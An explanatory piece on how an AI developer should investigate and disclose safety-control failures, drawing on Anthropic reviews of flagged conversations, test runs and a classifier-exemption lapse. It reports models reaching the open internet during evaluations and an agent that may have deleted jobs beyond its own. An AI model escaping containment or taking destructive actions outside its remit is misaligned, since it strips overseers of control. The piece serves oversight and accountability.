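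In Anthropic's review, for example, Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate testing exercises, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

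This is reassuring, but staff could read only what Sonnet 5 had flagged. Reading a random sample of the rest would not have helped much. If staff had read 300 unflagged exchanges and found nothing harmful, they could have been 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% were harmful, and 1% of 133 million is 1.33 million. It would be better to test the search on the exercises in which testers are known to have made harmful requests, and measure what share of them Sonnet 5 flagged.

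A company that searches its past tests for missed incidents should also state what the search covered. After incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during evaluations, which it had not noticed before. The office of US Representative Casar published a letter complaining that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and kinds of test the review covered, or whether there could be more incidents.

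The company should replace any passwords or keys that the failed control was protecting before the search finishes, because an attacker may be using them. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use one of those models, Mythos Preview, without classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks.

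The company should report what its search found in its notice to affected customers, or admit that it has no logs to search. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted the jobs was trying to delete only its own, but acknowledges that it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

The company also has to correct any safety claims that relied on the control. These might be in a contract, an answer to a customer's security questionnaire, or a promise on a web page that a filter checks every response. In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low" while the classifiers were off for contractors. In August it changed the February rating to "low". In its September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the risk from the new model "low, but still not negligible" and lists access controls for classifier exemptions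 among the protections.

Anthropic also said the discovery made it think other similar problems were more likely. A company that finds one control off because of a setting should find every other place it uses that setting and test the controls there.
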